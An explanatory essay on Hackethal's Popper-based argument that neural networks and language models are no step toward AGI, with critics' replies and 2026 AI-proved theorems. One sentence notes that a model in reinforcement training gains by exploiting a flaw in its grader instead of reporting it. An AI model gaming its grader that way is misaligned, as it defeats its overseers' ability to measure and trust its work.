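# Dennis Hackethal's argument that deep learning and language models do not lead to AGI

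## Who is Dennis Hackethal, and what theory of knowledge do they start from?

Dennis Hackethal is a software engineer who wrote *A Window on Intelligence* (2020), a book about how minds create knowledge and how a computer program could do the same. Such a program would be an artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Like the physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, Hackethal defines AGI as a program that can create explanations as people do. Others define it by the range of tasks a system can perform, and some of the disagreement about how near AGI is comes only from these different definitions.

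Hackethal's case against mainstream AI research rests on a theory of knowledge that comes from the philosopher of science Karl Popper (1902–1994). Popper held that people form theories by guessing and then look for errors in their guesses, and that they never derive theories from observations. Deutsch extended this view to minds and computers, and Hackethal adopted Deutsch's version.

### The podcast and the book

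Most of Hackethal's work on AGI dates from 2019 and 2020, when they hosted the podcast *Artificial Creativity*. Hackethal writes there, "We need to reject neuroscience and narrow-AI research," using "narrow AI" to mean existing AI research and systems. Hackethal wants researchers instead to work out how people create knowledge, and then to build a program that does it. The podcast takes its name from a chapter of Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), and Hackethal's reading lists for the episodes repeatedly include that book and two of Popper's, *Conjectures and Refutations* and *Objective Knowledge*.

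The book came out in March 2020. According to its jacket text, nobody has made any progress towards AGI because of mistakes by intelligence researchers. The topics of its ten chapters include psychotherapy and space travel. Chapter 7 covers current intelligence research, and chapter 8 covers the ethics and dangers of that research. Hackethal discussed the book on Christofer Lövgren's podcast, *Do Explain*. He had appeared there earlier in an episode that Lövgren titled *Why Worrying About AI Is Racist, with Dennis Hackethal*, a title that only makes sense if an AGI would be a person.

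All of this came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Hackethal was judging the AI of 2020 and earlier, so whether the judgement applies to language models depends on how general the argument is.

### The problem of induction

Induction is the supposed derivation or justification of general theories from repeated observations, such as concluding that the sun will always rise because it has risen every morning so far. In the eighteenth century, the Scottish philosopher David Hume pointed out that this inference needs the extra premise that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Logic can't establish this premise, because there is no contradiction in a world whose regularities stop tomorrow. Experience can't establish it either, because anyone who argues that the future will resemble the past because it always has already assumes it.

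Data alone do not settle what comes next. Suppose someone has measured three points, (1,1), (2,2) and (3,3). The formula y = x fits them exactly. So does y = x + c(x−1)(x−2)(x−3) for any constant c, because the added term is zero at all three points. At x = 4, the first formula gives 4 and the second gives 4 + 6c, which can be any number depending on c. A fourth measurement doesn't fix this, because putting one more factor in the added term again gives infinitely many formulas that fit every point.

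The natural retreat is to probability: perhaps the points don't prove y = x but make it likelier. Popper rejected this too. Velthoven and Marcus (2024), in *Problems in AI, their roots in philosophy, and implications for science*, treat that rejection as crucial for AI, because much of current AI works by raising the probability of whatever agrees with the data. The three points show what is right in Popper's position. Call the straight line A and the first rival B. Both give the observed points with certainty, so Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, yields

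P(A | data) / P(B | data) = P(A) / P(B).

The measurements don't change the odds between the two, so if A is the better bet, it already was beforehand, for a reason that did not come from these data. Machine learning researchers call such a built-in preference inductive bias.

The equation does not establish Popper's full claim. Both formulas may gain probability while the many others that missed a point lose it, and a Bayesian will say that this is exactly what it means for evidence to support them. Velthoven and Marcus relay another argument from the podcaster Brett Hall. "All swans are white" is logically equivalent to "all non-white things are non-swans", so if a white swan supports the statement, a red pen must support it as well. Philosophers have known a version of this puzzle for decades as the raven paradox. It is not decisive, because many Bayesians accept the conclusion and add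 that the pen's support is minute.

### Conjecture and criticism

In the first chapter of *Objective Knowledge*, Popper agreed with Hume about the logic but denied that anyone needs induction. Observations cannot establish a general theory, but they can contradict one. If the measurement at x = 4 comes out as 4, formula B is wrong, while formula A has survived the test but has not been established.

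Even a refutation can be mistaken. A reader wrote in a letter to *Times Higher Education* that deciding a theory has failed is always a matter of judgement, since an apparent black swan may be a goose seen in bad light.

Nor does observation come first. In *Conjectures and Refutations* Popper recalls telling a class of students to observe carefully and write down what they had observed. They asked, sensibly, what he wanted them to observe. Without a problem and some expectations there is nothing in particular to look for. So on Popper's account knowledge grows in a cycle, and a case from the opening chapter of Hackethal, in *A Window on Intelligence*, can serve to illustrate it:

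1. Someone notices a problem, which in Hackethal's definition is a conflict between ideas. Navigators needed accurate logarithm tables, and the tables that human calculators compiled contained errors that cost lives.
2. Someone conjectures a solution. Johann Müller, and later Charles Babbage, proposed a machine, the difference engine, to do the calculating.
3. They and others criticise it, by argument or by test, and discard the versions in which they find errors.
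4. Whatever survives is a tentative solution. It has no certificate of truth and no probability attached.
5. The solution brings new problems, and the cycle starts again. Babbage went on from a machine for tables to a design for a universal computer.

Popper held that a conjecture can come from anywhere, including a hunch or a dream. In *Machine Guessing*, Miller follows Popper in comparing the process to biological evolution, where blind variation is followed by selective retention, except that people use reason when selecting. Hackethal goes further, saying that when a programmer jumps to some solution, tries variants and eliminates the bad ones, that is evolution, "no metaphor". They also call this process creativity and hold that it drives all human problem solving.

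The theory leads to an unusual way of talking about belief. In a discussion of animal suffering on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter told Hackethal that their view would need an extremely high credence, or degree of belief, to justify what was at stake. Hackethal answered, "I don't use credences or justifications for ideas." They hold a view until they learn of a criticism they haven't addressed. *An exchange with Bruce Nielson* reproduces a passage in which Popper responds similarly to the charge of irrationalism, asking whether someone who believes in induction is really more rational than a critic who tries to anticipate and eliminate mistakes.

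Popper did not persuade most philosophers of science, and Velthoven and Marcus, who are on his side, concede that his ideas have been "remarkably unsuccessful" in academia. Norton (2024), in *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism*, concludes that the project was bound to fail because science is inductive throughout, and he faults philosophers for being unable to explain why induction works. Frederick (2020), in *Falsificationism and the Pragmatic Problem of Induction*, makes a narrower objection. He thinks Popper resolved the problem of induction but not the practical version of it. An engineer has to build a bridge on some theory, and if surviving tests lends a theory no support, she has no clear reason to choose the one that survived. Both objections leave the arithmetic of the three points intact but cast doubt on the step from "data alone do not select a theory" to "data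 never favour one". Anyone arguing against learning from data needs to be clear about which of these two claims they are using.

### What Deutsch adds

Popper explains how people reject theories, while Deutsch is more concerned with what makes a surviving theory good. *The Beginning of Infinity* argues that a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that its parts cannot be changed without ruining the explanation. Deutsch's example is the seasons. In the Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves while her daughter is in the underworld. The myth would account for winter just as well with a different goddess, or with anger instead of grief. The modern explanation, that the Earth's axis is tilted, is hard to vary. It implies that the two hemispheres have opposite seasons, and if they didn't, there would be no easy way to repair it.

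The same test applies to the three points. Suppose they are the positions of a puck on smooth ice after one, two and three seconds. The line y = x then follows from the law of inertia. The rival formula needs a force that pushes the puck off course and brings it back at exactly each whole second, and nothing determines how strong that force is. A follower of Deutsch rejects this formula before any fourth measurement because it lacks an explanation.

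Hackethal applies the idea to software. Most changes to a good program would harm its performance, and few would improve it. A bad program is easy to vary, either because someone could improve it by removing or changing parts, or because it fits no particular purpose.

Deutsch also argues that people are universal explainers, meaning that they can in principle understand anything that can be explained. Deutsch's 2012 *Aeon* essay "How Close Are We to Creating Artificial Intelligence" centres on the argument that AGI is possible because computation is universal. A universal computer with enough time and memory can simulate any physical process as finely as one likes. A brain is a physical object, so some program can do whatever a brain does, including create explanations. Hackethal accepts this argument and adds that such a simulation is not fake, since "the information processing is the same".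 The physicist Roger Penrose disputes the first premise and suspects that brains use physics no computer can reproduce.

If the argument holds, it shows that the program exists, but not how to write it or which methods could find it. In the same essay, Deutsch says the missing piece is philosophical, because nobody knows how people come up with explanations. He compares hoping for an AGI without that understanding to hoping that skyscrapers will fly once they are tall enough. Hackethal, "following Deutsch", also takes the ability to criticise ideas to be binary, so that a creature either has it or lacks it entirely. This matters a great deal because, if the ability has no degrees, a system's performance could keep improving without bringing it any closer to having that ability.

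Hackethal has tried to supply the missing piece with a "neo-Darwinian theory of the mind", which treats ideas as replicators that, like genes, cause copies of themselves to be made. Ideas copy themselves within a mind and compete for room there, copying errors produce new ones, and creativity is supposed to emerge from the competition. The sharpest published criticism is *Some Criticisms of the Neo-Darwinian Theory of the Mind* (2021) by Ella Hoeppner, a software engineer and fellow Popperian. Hoeppner argues that a mind full of duplicates wastes memory and that a simple counter attached to each idea would serve the same purpose. The more serious objection is that copying errors might account for conjecture, but the theory does not explain why such a mind would start looking for contradictions among its ideas and trying to resolve them. Without an explanation of how criticism arises, Hackethal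 has a standard for AGI but no worked-out mechanism that meets it.

### How neural networks and language models learn

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Velthoven and Marcus give the example of a network that sorts photographs into cats and dogs. Engineers feed it labelled pictures, and a loss function turns its mistakes into a single number, L. For each parameter w, the training program computes how L would change if w moved slightly. It then lowers L by replacing w with w − η·∂L/∂w, where η sets the step size and is kept small. The program repeats this many times over the whole collection, and the engineers then test the network on pictures they had held back. Results are usually good on pictures similar to the training set and less dependable on very different ones.

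In pretraining, the first stage of training, the models behind today's chatbots mostly learn to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. This differs slightly from filling in masked words, which is how Velthoven and Marcus describe language models. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that came next, about 0.69 for a probability of one half and 0.11 for nine tenths. Developers then improve the model by reinforcement learning. The model writes many attempts at a task, and a grader scores them. The grader may be a second model that imitates human preferences, or a program that runs the code or checks the proof. Training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This stage requires a way to score attempts, but not a correct answer for the model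 to copy.

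## Why does Hackethal hold that neural networks are no step toward AGI?

Hackethal could grant that this kind of training works very well and still deny that it brings AGI any closer. The objection concerns where knowledge comes from, so it applies to a network that wins every benchmark as much as to one that confuses cats with dogs. Hackethal's available statements, which predate ChatGPT, are aimed at "narrow AI" in general. Getting from there to a verdict on neural networks takes five steps:

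1. Knowledge arises only by conjecture and criticism. Hackethal states this.
2. Training a network on data is an attempt at induction. This is a reconstruction, though Ella Hoeppner states it outright.
3. So a trained network creates no knowledge. This too is a reconstruction.
4. An AGI must create knowledge. Hackethal states this.
5. So better networks are not partial progress toward AGI. Hackethal states this about AI research as a whole.

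### From programmers to programs

In the opening chapter of their book, Hackethal says that a programmer works by guessing and eliminating, and that "there is no other way". They extend this claim to all human problem solving, but it bears on machines only if it holds for anything that creates knowledge.

An obvious counterexample is 3x + 5 = 20, which anyone can solve without guessing by subtracting 5 and dividing by 3. A Popperian can reply that someone once had to conjecture the rules of algebra, and that whoever applies them only uses that knowledge. That is a fair reply, but an AGI would also be a program that only follows its instructions. So running some programs must create knowledge while running others only uses it, and the argument depends on being able to distinguish the two kinds of program.

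Hoeppner counts neural networks among the programs that create no knowledge. In *The Case for a Critical Rationalist Approach to AGI* (2019), she writes that deep learning resembles an attempt at induction rather than repeated conjecture and criticism, because it tries to generalise from patterns in data. She concludes that such methods "will never lead to AGI", however useful they are for particular problems. Hackethal probably agrees, though the explicit argument is Hoeppner's. One of their podcast reading lists includes an interview with Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who works on causation, alongside Popper's chapter on induction, and their interview with Lövgren covered both induction and the problems with current research. Popperians think induction is impossible, so they can say only that training attempts it. This leaves open what a network is doing when it succeeds.

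If training creates no knowledge, any knowledge in a network must come from somewhere else. Hackethal's chapter suggests that it comes from the programmer: "The origin of every program is the programmer's creativity." In *The Critical Rationalist View on Artificial Intelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, another critical rationalist likewise writes that the programmers of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, "expended the creativity". A reader objected that a successor, AlphaZero, had started with only the rules and taught itself chess, shogi and Go. A defender of the post answered that AlphaZero's developers knew self-play would work for chess and not for poetry, and that this was already knowledge about the domain.

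The developers did supply some of AlphaZero's knowledge, but only a small part of it. They could not have written down how it would evaluate a position. And if they get credit for everything AlphaZero learned because they chose its learning method, then evolution should get credit for everything people learn.

Hackethal's test for a good program also poses a problem for this argument. A program passes if most changes would make it worse, and Hackethal holds that such adaptation results from evolution. Training pushes a network toward a similar state, in which few small changes to the parameters would lower the loss, and no programmer picked those parameters. Hackethal could reply that engineers can often delete a large share of a network's parameters with little harm, whereas every part of a good program is supposed to matter. Even if that makes the network a poor program, it doesn't make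 the programmer the source of what the network does well.

Almost everyone who accepts Hackethal's definition of AGI will agree that an AGI must create knowledge. Deutsch now adds another condition. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* recounts that after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a test for a future GPT-8, Deutsch replied that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations". By that standard, a model that produced a correct new theory on request might still not qualify. Hackethal's argument doesn't need this condition.

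The claim in the book's blurb that "we have made no progress" resembles Deutsch's earlier statement that the field had made "no progress whatever" in six decades. In a LessWrong discussion of Deutsch's essay, *David Deutsch on Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*, one reader disagreed, citing Bayesian networks and some neural networks as important advances.

Hoeppner's 2019 essay also gives reasons for Hackethal's call to reject neuroscience. Copying a brain neuron by neuron would require better scanners, waste computing power on simulating cells and carry over whatever design flaws evolution left. Someone who understood what the mind does at a high level could write the program directly. But in the notes to a July 2020 episode with Hoeppner, Hackethal reports having changed their mind about how urgently people should pursue whole-brain emulation, the simulation of an entire brain. They also repeat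 that maybe a handful of people in the world work on AGI with an approach nobody has refuted, and count Hoeppner among them.

### Why the conclusion needs creativity to be all or nothing

If trained networks create no knowledge and an AGI must, then a trained network is not an AGI. It could still be a step toward one, just as building better wings is progress toward an aircraft. To conclude that networks are no progress toward AGI, Hackethal also needs the premise that a system is either creative or not, with no degrees in between. If that is true, improving a network can't make it slightly more creative.

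Hackethal thinks the ability to criticise ideas is all-or-nothing, and that people have it and all other animals lack it. The notes to their Do Explain interview about their book list "why animals aren't intelligent or conscious" as a topic. The LessWrong post takes the same view of dogs, describing their abilities as algorithms that evolution wrote and that experience can at most tune. A critical rationalist might describe a neural network the same way.

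The post supports the premise with an analogy to computers. Manufacturers put general-purpose chips in washing machines because universality is cheap, and a partly universal chip would be harder to make. Similarly, conjecture and criticism have no built-in restriction to certain problems, and restricting them would take extra work. So whatever can create some knowledge can create any knowledge, and AGI will arrive in a single jump. Hackethal put "The Jump to Universality", a chapter of Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity*, on the reading list for an episode whose other references include OpenAI's announcement of an investment by Microsoft.

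Such jumps do exist. In a logic circuit, an AND gate outputs 1 when both of its inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 when at least one of them is. Switching an input from 0 to 1 never switches either gate's output from 1 to 0, and the same is true of any circuit of only these gates, however large. So no such circuit can act as a NOT gate, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. Adding NOT gates lets engineers build a circuit for any function from a fixed number of bits to one bit.

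But the AND and OR gates stay in the finished machine. An engineer who had only those gates needed just one more part to reach universality, even though the circuits were still far from universal in what they could compute. Babbage's route from the difference engine to a universal computer is a similar historical case.

Hackethal's account of human origins has the same feature. As Hoeppner reports it, the ideas in the minds of some pre-human species stayed much the same for life, until a genetic mutation allowed one or more of them to copy themselves. The replicating ideas then competed, and general intelligence eventually followed. Just before the mutation, the species had no creativity, yet its brain was already most of what evolution needed. The same might be true of a neural network. Hackethal must therefore also claim that existing AI contains nothing the missing program could use and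 that nobody can learn how to write that program from it. The book's complaint about the "mistakes" of intelligence researchers suggests that Hackethal believes this. But this is a claim about engineering, and no argument about induction can settle it.

The all-or-nothing premise is open to dispute. Under the LessWrong post, one commenter argued that anything able to generate ideas, test them and run experiments could in theory also scuba dive and run a nail salon. A reader then brought up Adam, a laboratory robot that generates hypotheses about yeast, designs experiments that could falsify as many of them as possible, and runs the experiments. By the reader's account, Adam rediscovered parts of cell biology, and later versions found new things about genes, but it doesn't play the piano or chess.

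Adam looks like a counterexample, because it can frame hypotheses only in the terms its designers gave it. It also answers the post's question of how anyone would limit conjecture and criticism to a subset of problems. Designers can fix the vocabulary in which the program guesses. A critical rationalist can say that guessing in someone else's vocabulary is not creativity. But that makes creativity all or nothing by definition, because it then means being able to invent any concept.

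### Ideas that copy themselves

Hackethal would instead build a program that works as their neo-Darwinian theory of the mind describes, with ideas as replicators. It would have no external score like the loss function that engineers write for a neural network. The ideas that prevail would be the ones that get themselves copied most.

Hackethal's correction to a September 2020 episode illustrates how they apply the theory. In the episode, about Elon Musk's brain-implant company Neuralink, they had said that memories always consist of long-lived, self-replicating ideas. In the correction, they allow that a memory can consist of short-lived ideas if those ideas copy themselves often and accurately. Hackethal repeatedly cites Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*, which uses longevity, fecundity and copying fidelity to explain why some replicators spread.

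Replication is supposed to do more than existing evolutionary software does. Programmers have long bred programs by mutation and selection, and one of Hackethal's reading lists includes John Koza's *Genetic Programming*, a standard work on the technique. The same list mentions "remaining problems with evolutionary algorithms" that Hackethal had outlined. So Hackethal does not think a program is creative just because it varies and selects.

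### Hoeppner's three criticisms

Hoeppner's first criticism, in *Some Criticisms of the Neo-Darwinian Theory of the Mind*, is that the copies are unnecessary. Suppose a mind holds 60 copies of idea A, 30 of B and 10 of C, and picks one at random to copy next. It picks A with probability 0.6. If the mind instead stores each idea once, with weights of 60, 30 and 10, and picks in proportion to the weights, the probability of A is the same. After A has copied itself, its share is 61/101 in both versions. A faulty copy of A enters the weighted version as a new idea with weight 1. If each idea takes up one kilobyte, the first mind needs 100 kilobytes and the second needs three, plus a few bytes for the weights.

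In the reply Hoeppner quotes, Hackethal traces Hoeppner's view to Donald Campbell, a psychologist who thought variation and selective retention were enough for evolution. Hackethal is "agnostic" about whether replication is necessary, but writes that with it "we can explain a great many things that we couldn't" without it, or not as well and as easily. Hoeppner answers that the two versions behave identically, so anything one can explain, the other can too. She is right as long as the copies are interchangeable. If it mattered where in the mind a copy sits or which ideas surround it, replacing the copies with a single number would lose information. Hackethal could defend replication this way, but doesn't in the passage Hoeppner quotes.

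Replication might better explain how intelligence began, because a mutation that lets an idea copy itself seems simpler than one that installs a system of weights. Hoeppner's second criticism is that the copying mutation would have harmed the animal. A brain that had never held replicating ideas would have had little spare memory for them, so the copies would have taken space from ideas the animal needed. She compares the result to brain cancer and thinks natural selection would have removed the trait.

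This is plausible but not decisive. Nearly half of the human genome comes from jumping genes, stretches of DNA that copy themselves within a genome, and they did not wipe out their hosts. But carrying DNA is a small burden, and neither Hoeppner nor Hackethal can settle the matter without knowing how large a burden memory was for a pre-human brain.

Hoeppner's third criticism is that neither version explains criticism. This is her most damaging point, because it also applies to the version with weights. Her rival theory, which she presents in *The Current State of CTP Theory*, starts from Popper's remark that "criticism invariably consists in pointing out some contradiction". Hackethal's theory also depends on contradictions, since it defines a problem as a conflict between ideas. But an idea can be good at getting itself copied even if it contradicts everything else in the mind. Deutsch holds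 that some ideas spread through a culture by disabling people's ability to criticise them. If ideas within a single mind competed in the same way, the winners might include some that stop the mind from looking for errors. Hoeppner allows that a search for contradictions could develop in Hackethal's system, but she sees no reason why selection would favour it.

The mathematics of replication makes the gap easier to see. Let xᵢ be the share of idea i among all the copies in a mind, and fᵢ the average number of copies that each instance of it leaves behind. Ignoring mutation, its next share is

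xᵢ′ = xᵢfᵢ / Σⱼ xⱼfⱼ.

If fᵢ is proportional to the probability, under idea i, of what the mind then observed, this is Bayes's theorem. A mind whose ideas multiplied according to how well they predicted would be updating credences, which Hackethal says minds don't use. He can answer that ideas multiply for some other reason, but then he has to name that reason and connect it with finding errors.

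The missing account of criticism also weakens the case against neural networks. To say that a trained network doesn't conjecture and criticise, one must be able to recognise that process in a running program. Hoeppner judges by resemblance, and critical rationalists cannot yet formalise "idea", "explanation" or "criticism", a limitation acknowledged in the LessWrong post.

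## Do critics and recent AI results refute the argument?

Anyone who holds that induction is impossible has to explain why neural networks work. If training relies on induction, it should fail, yet trained networks recognise faces that were not in their training pictures.

Part of the disagreement is over the word "induction". *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls machine learning "automated induction" and adds that its practical success does not solve the philosophical problem of induction. *Practical machine learning is learning on small samples* (2025) rejects the label, arguing that learning means selecting a hypothesis that fits the training data, and that induction happens only later, when someone applies the hypothesis to new cases. But this only moves the problem to the later step, because people train networks in order to use them on new cases.

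Nielson and Elton (2021), in *Induction, Popper, and machine learning*, answer that "induction" refers to two different things. Baconian induction, named after the philosopher Francis Bacon, means concluding from many white swans that all swans are white, and treating that conclusion as justified. They say that no such process exists. Statistical induction, which does exist, means using a sample to estimate how common white swans are. Its predictions are useful but not guaranteed. A sample from sixteenth-century Europe would have put white swans at 100%, because the black ones lived in Australia. Only someone who already suspected that location mattered would have known to sample elsewhere.

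Vaden Masrani, a critical rationalist who works in machine learning, thinks there was never a puzzle to solve. In *An exchange with Bruce Nielson*, he argues that Hume showed only that observations do not logically entail a general law, so people can still look at observations and guess one. He also quotes a passage from Popper's *Realism and the Aim of Science* about an "inductive machine". Steel and copper balls roll out of a pipe in an order that follows some rule, such as steel balls always coming in threes. The machine has a detector and counters, and its builders have adjusted it to the kind of rule the balls follow, but not to the specific rule. Popper says that such a machine could form hypotheses, test them and eliminate the bad ones, and that "it may thus learn from experience". It succeeds because its builders matched it to its world, and no one could have learned by induction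 whether they had.

Masrani concludes that machine learning works because people pick datasets in which the right sort of pattern exists. This defends Popper but raises a problem for Hackethal's argument. In the reconstructed argument, "a trained network creates no knowledge" is inferred from "training is an attempt at induction". But Popper's machine follows an inductive rule while also conjecturing and eliminating, so a system can be inductive and still do what Popper thought produces knowledge. Masrani doesn't draw this conclusion, and describes machine learning as a tool that finds patterns and "doesn't theorize".

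### Why every learner needs a bias

Nielson later found support in the work of Tom Mitchell, who wrote a standard textbook on machine learning. In *The Critical Rationalist Case For Induction!?*, an episode of his podcast The Theory of Anything, Nielson says he thinks Popper's case against induction and Mitchell's argument for the "futility of bias free learning" are the same argument in different terms.

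A small example shows how Mitchell's argument works. Suppose three yes-or-no features, such as whether the cap is red, divide mushrooms into eight kinds. There are 2⁸ = 256 ways to sort the eight kinds into edible and poisonous. Learning the truth about five kinds rules out all but 2³ = 8 of these sortings. The remaining eight cover every possible combination for the other three kinds, so each of those kinds is edible in four sortings and poisonous in four. Learning about two more kinds leaves two sortings, one in which the last kind is edible and one in which it is poisonous. A learner with no prior preference among the 256 sortings therefore has no basis for classifying a kind it hasn't learned about.

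This is the three-point problem again, with a finite number of answers. Popperians and machine learning researchers agree on this, though they disagree about what the necessary inductive bias contains. A defender of Hackethal can say that engineers supplied the bias, so the knowledge was theirs. But engineers use much the same kind of network for photographs, prose and computer code, so what is particular to each must come from training, not the built-in bias. People need a bias too. Popper thought that babies are born with expectations, and he didn't conclude that they can't learn.

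### Is training a kind of evolution?

Nielson and Elton also argue that most AI algorithms already work by trial and error. They take their account of trial and error from Donald Campbell, the psychologist to whom Hackethal traced Hoeppner's view, and break it into steps: start with a problem, generate candidate solutions, measure how well they do, keep the better ones over time, and repeat. In their view, deep learning follows these steps in two loops, one inside the other. In the outer loop, engineers give a network random parameters, choose settings such as the step size, train it, and try other settings. The inner loop adjusts the parameters step by step.

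The comparison with evolution fits the outer loop well, since engineers try many versions and keep the best, but it fits the inner loop badly. Take a model with a single parameter w and a loss of w². At w = 3, the loss is 9 and the slope is 6. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent moves w to 3 − 0.1 × 6 = 2.4, where the loss is 5.76. A program that imitated evolution would have tried several values near 3 and kept the best one. Gradient descent tries none of them, because the slope gives the direction. It doesn't discard failures either. With a step size of 1.1, it moves w from 3 to −3.6, where the loss is 12.96, and continues from there.

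Reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores many attempts, is closer to the recipe, but it doesn't include criticism of the grader. A scientist can decide that the test was at fault, for example when a supposed black swan turns out to be a goose. If a model in training finds a flaw in its grader, it scores higher by exploiting the flaw than by pointing it out.

Masrani objects that the recipe fits any algorithm. Nielson and Elton had said that the naive Bayes classifier, a simple program that assigns items to categories by probability, learns without trial and error. Masrani replied that the program computes a score for every category and keeps the highest, so it follows the recipe step by step. Worse, Nielson and Elton define the improvement of candidates as "knowledge-creation", so whatever follows the recipe creates knowledge by definition. Elton accepted the criticisms and called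 the framework too "meta" to yield anything interesting yet.

Nielson answered that he had been looking for a counterexample to Campbell, and that linear regression was a better one. Linear regression fits a straight line to data, usually by gradient descent, but a formula can also find the line in one step. For a line y = bx, the best slope is b = Σxy / Σx², which gives 14/14 = 1 for the points (1,1), (2,2) and (3,3). Gradient descent approaches the same answer over many steps.

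If the slope counts as knowledge, then a formula produced it without any guesses being tested, which is awkward for the claim that knowledge arises only by conjecture and criticism. A defender will say that the knowledge was created by whoever guessed that a straight line would fit, and for regression that is reasonable. But the defender is then relying on the claim that people supplied everything important in advance, rather than on the impossibility of induction. How plausible that claim is depends on the system and on what it produced.

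### New theorems in 2026

Mathematics is a good place to test that claim because a model can't copy the solution to an open problem from its training text, and a computer can check a proof without relying on anyone's opinion of the model.

In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on more than 370 problems. Retraction Watch (October 2026) reported in "OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts..." that OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, relays *Quanta Magazine*'s observation that most of the results came from a single prompt.

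On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that the important zeros of a certain function all lie on a single line, which limits how far the count of prime numbers can differ from its expected value. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independently written checkers had accepted the proof.

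The result of 2 December is the most interesting one for a Popperian. An operator on a Hilbert space is a rule that moves the points of an infinite-dimensional space linearly, without stretching any of them by more than a fixed factor. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every operator maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the zero point and the whole space. Anthropic published an operator that does not, and credited it to an internal Claude model. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) rebuilt the accompanying Lean proof in isolation and passed it through three checkers. The counterexample refutes Enflo's *On the invariant subspace problem in Hilbert spaces* (2023), which had announced a proof that every operator has such a subspace.

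A single operator here refutes a statement about all operators, which is how Popper said universal statements are refuted. Generalising from past cases would have given the wrong answer, because every operator on such a space that mathematicians had settled had an invariant part. An operator shown to lack one would already have solved the problem. Mathematicians already had counterexamples in a wider class of spaces, so the model had earlier ideas to build on. However it used them, it did not simply extend the observed pattern.

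### People supplied the knowledge

A defender can still look for the human source of each result, and sometimes it is easy to find. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record rank of an elliptic curve, a measure of how rich the curve's rational solutions are, from at least 29 to at least 32. The searches used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, according to "Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits" (*Quanta Magazine*, November 2026). Elkies deserves a large part of the credit.

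The evidence from the Riemann proof is mixed. Torres recounts that *Quanta* described months of repeated work in which an expert guided the model. Alpöge steered it toward combining two ideas from a simpler setting, but the finished argument depends on areas of number theory in which he is not an expert. There is less evidence that humans contributed ideas to the invariant subspace result. A single prompt that states a problem doesn't contain its solution, and according to Go Check Yourself, Anthropic's researchers read the paper, confirmed it and improved its presentation after the model had produced the idea.

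That leaves the training text, which is full of human mathematics. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told *Quanta* that the Riemann argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. A human proof might well have done the same. Andrew Wiles relied on decades of other people's work to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, and people still credit him with creating something new. This reply separates models from mathematicians only if it includes a way to tell using old ideas from creating new ones that doesn't depend on who did the work.

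### A proof is not an explanation

Hackethal and Deutsch define AGI by the ability to create explanations, so a defender can accept every theorem and say that none of them is an explanation. The Riemann proof partly supports this reply. Torres quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who expects that distilling the proof's ideas will take years. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) is a 265-page guide to the proof, written with Claude and two other AI systems. The draft reduces the hypothesis to thirteen unproved statements in classical terms and takes some of its inputs from the Lean code.

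But there may still be something in the proof to understand, even though people don't understand it yet. The same point doesn't apply to the invariant subspace problem, where researchers could read the argument. In a version for children, Go Check Yourself describes the operator as a stack of tiny shifting blocks. Someone who follows the construction can see why the general claim fails.

The reply works better if "explanation" means an account of how some part of the world works, since none of these three results is a new theory in physics or biology. A defender can reasonably say that proving a stated theorem, with a checker to catch every mistake, is easier to automate than noticing that a theory of nature is wrong and inventing a better one. But Hackethal's argument requires that trained networks create no knowledge, and a newly proved theorem is knowledge. A defender who makes this reply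 therefore gives up that premise and claims only that networks have not yet created one kind of knowledge.

### The systems do conjecture and criticise

A Popperian might also conclude that the models found these results by conjecture and criticism, which Popperians consider the only way anyone finds anything. Some evidence comes from an earlier Claude project, which produced a partial result about the zeros in the Riemann hypothesis in August 2026. Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found* recounts about sixty launches and includes a section on starting over. In a record of one run, Anthropic explains that the "referees" who examined the work were other copies of Claude. Anthropic also says that Claude was sceptical of its own finding at first and recommended that a human number theorist validate it.

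This looks like guessing and error-correction, but Claude wrote the account itself from the logs, and the record omits its private reasoning, so the search may have been messier than the account suggests. Still, the work was divided between proposing an argument and looking for mistakes in it, and people eventually checked the mathematics.

Accepting this leaves Popper's theory of knowledge fully intact, but it leaves Hackethal's conclusion unsupported, because that conclusion depended on trained systems being unable to conjecture and criticise. The weak point was inferring what a system can do from how it came about. Natural selection produced human brains, which understand things, without understanding anything itself. Similarly, training could be as uncreative as Hoeppner says and still produce a system that is creative when it runs.

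A defender could answer that real creativity is universal, so a model that invents proofs but not theories of nature doesn't have it. That reply brings back the all-or-nothing premise, and the whole argument then depends on it.

### What would count against the thesis?

Sam Altman asked Deutsch about a future GPT-8 that solved quantum gravity, the problem of reconciling quantum theory with gravity, and could explain why it had chosen that problem and how it had solved it. According to The Decoder, Deutsch said this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence. He also holds that nobody can test for AGI the way they test software, because people are distinguished by a history of choosing what matters to them.

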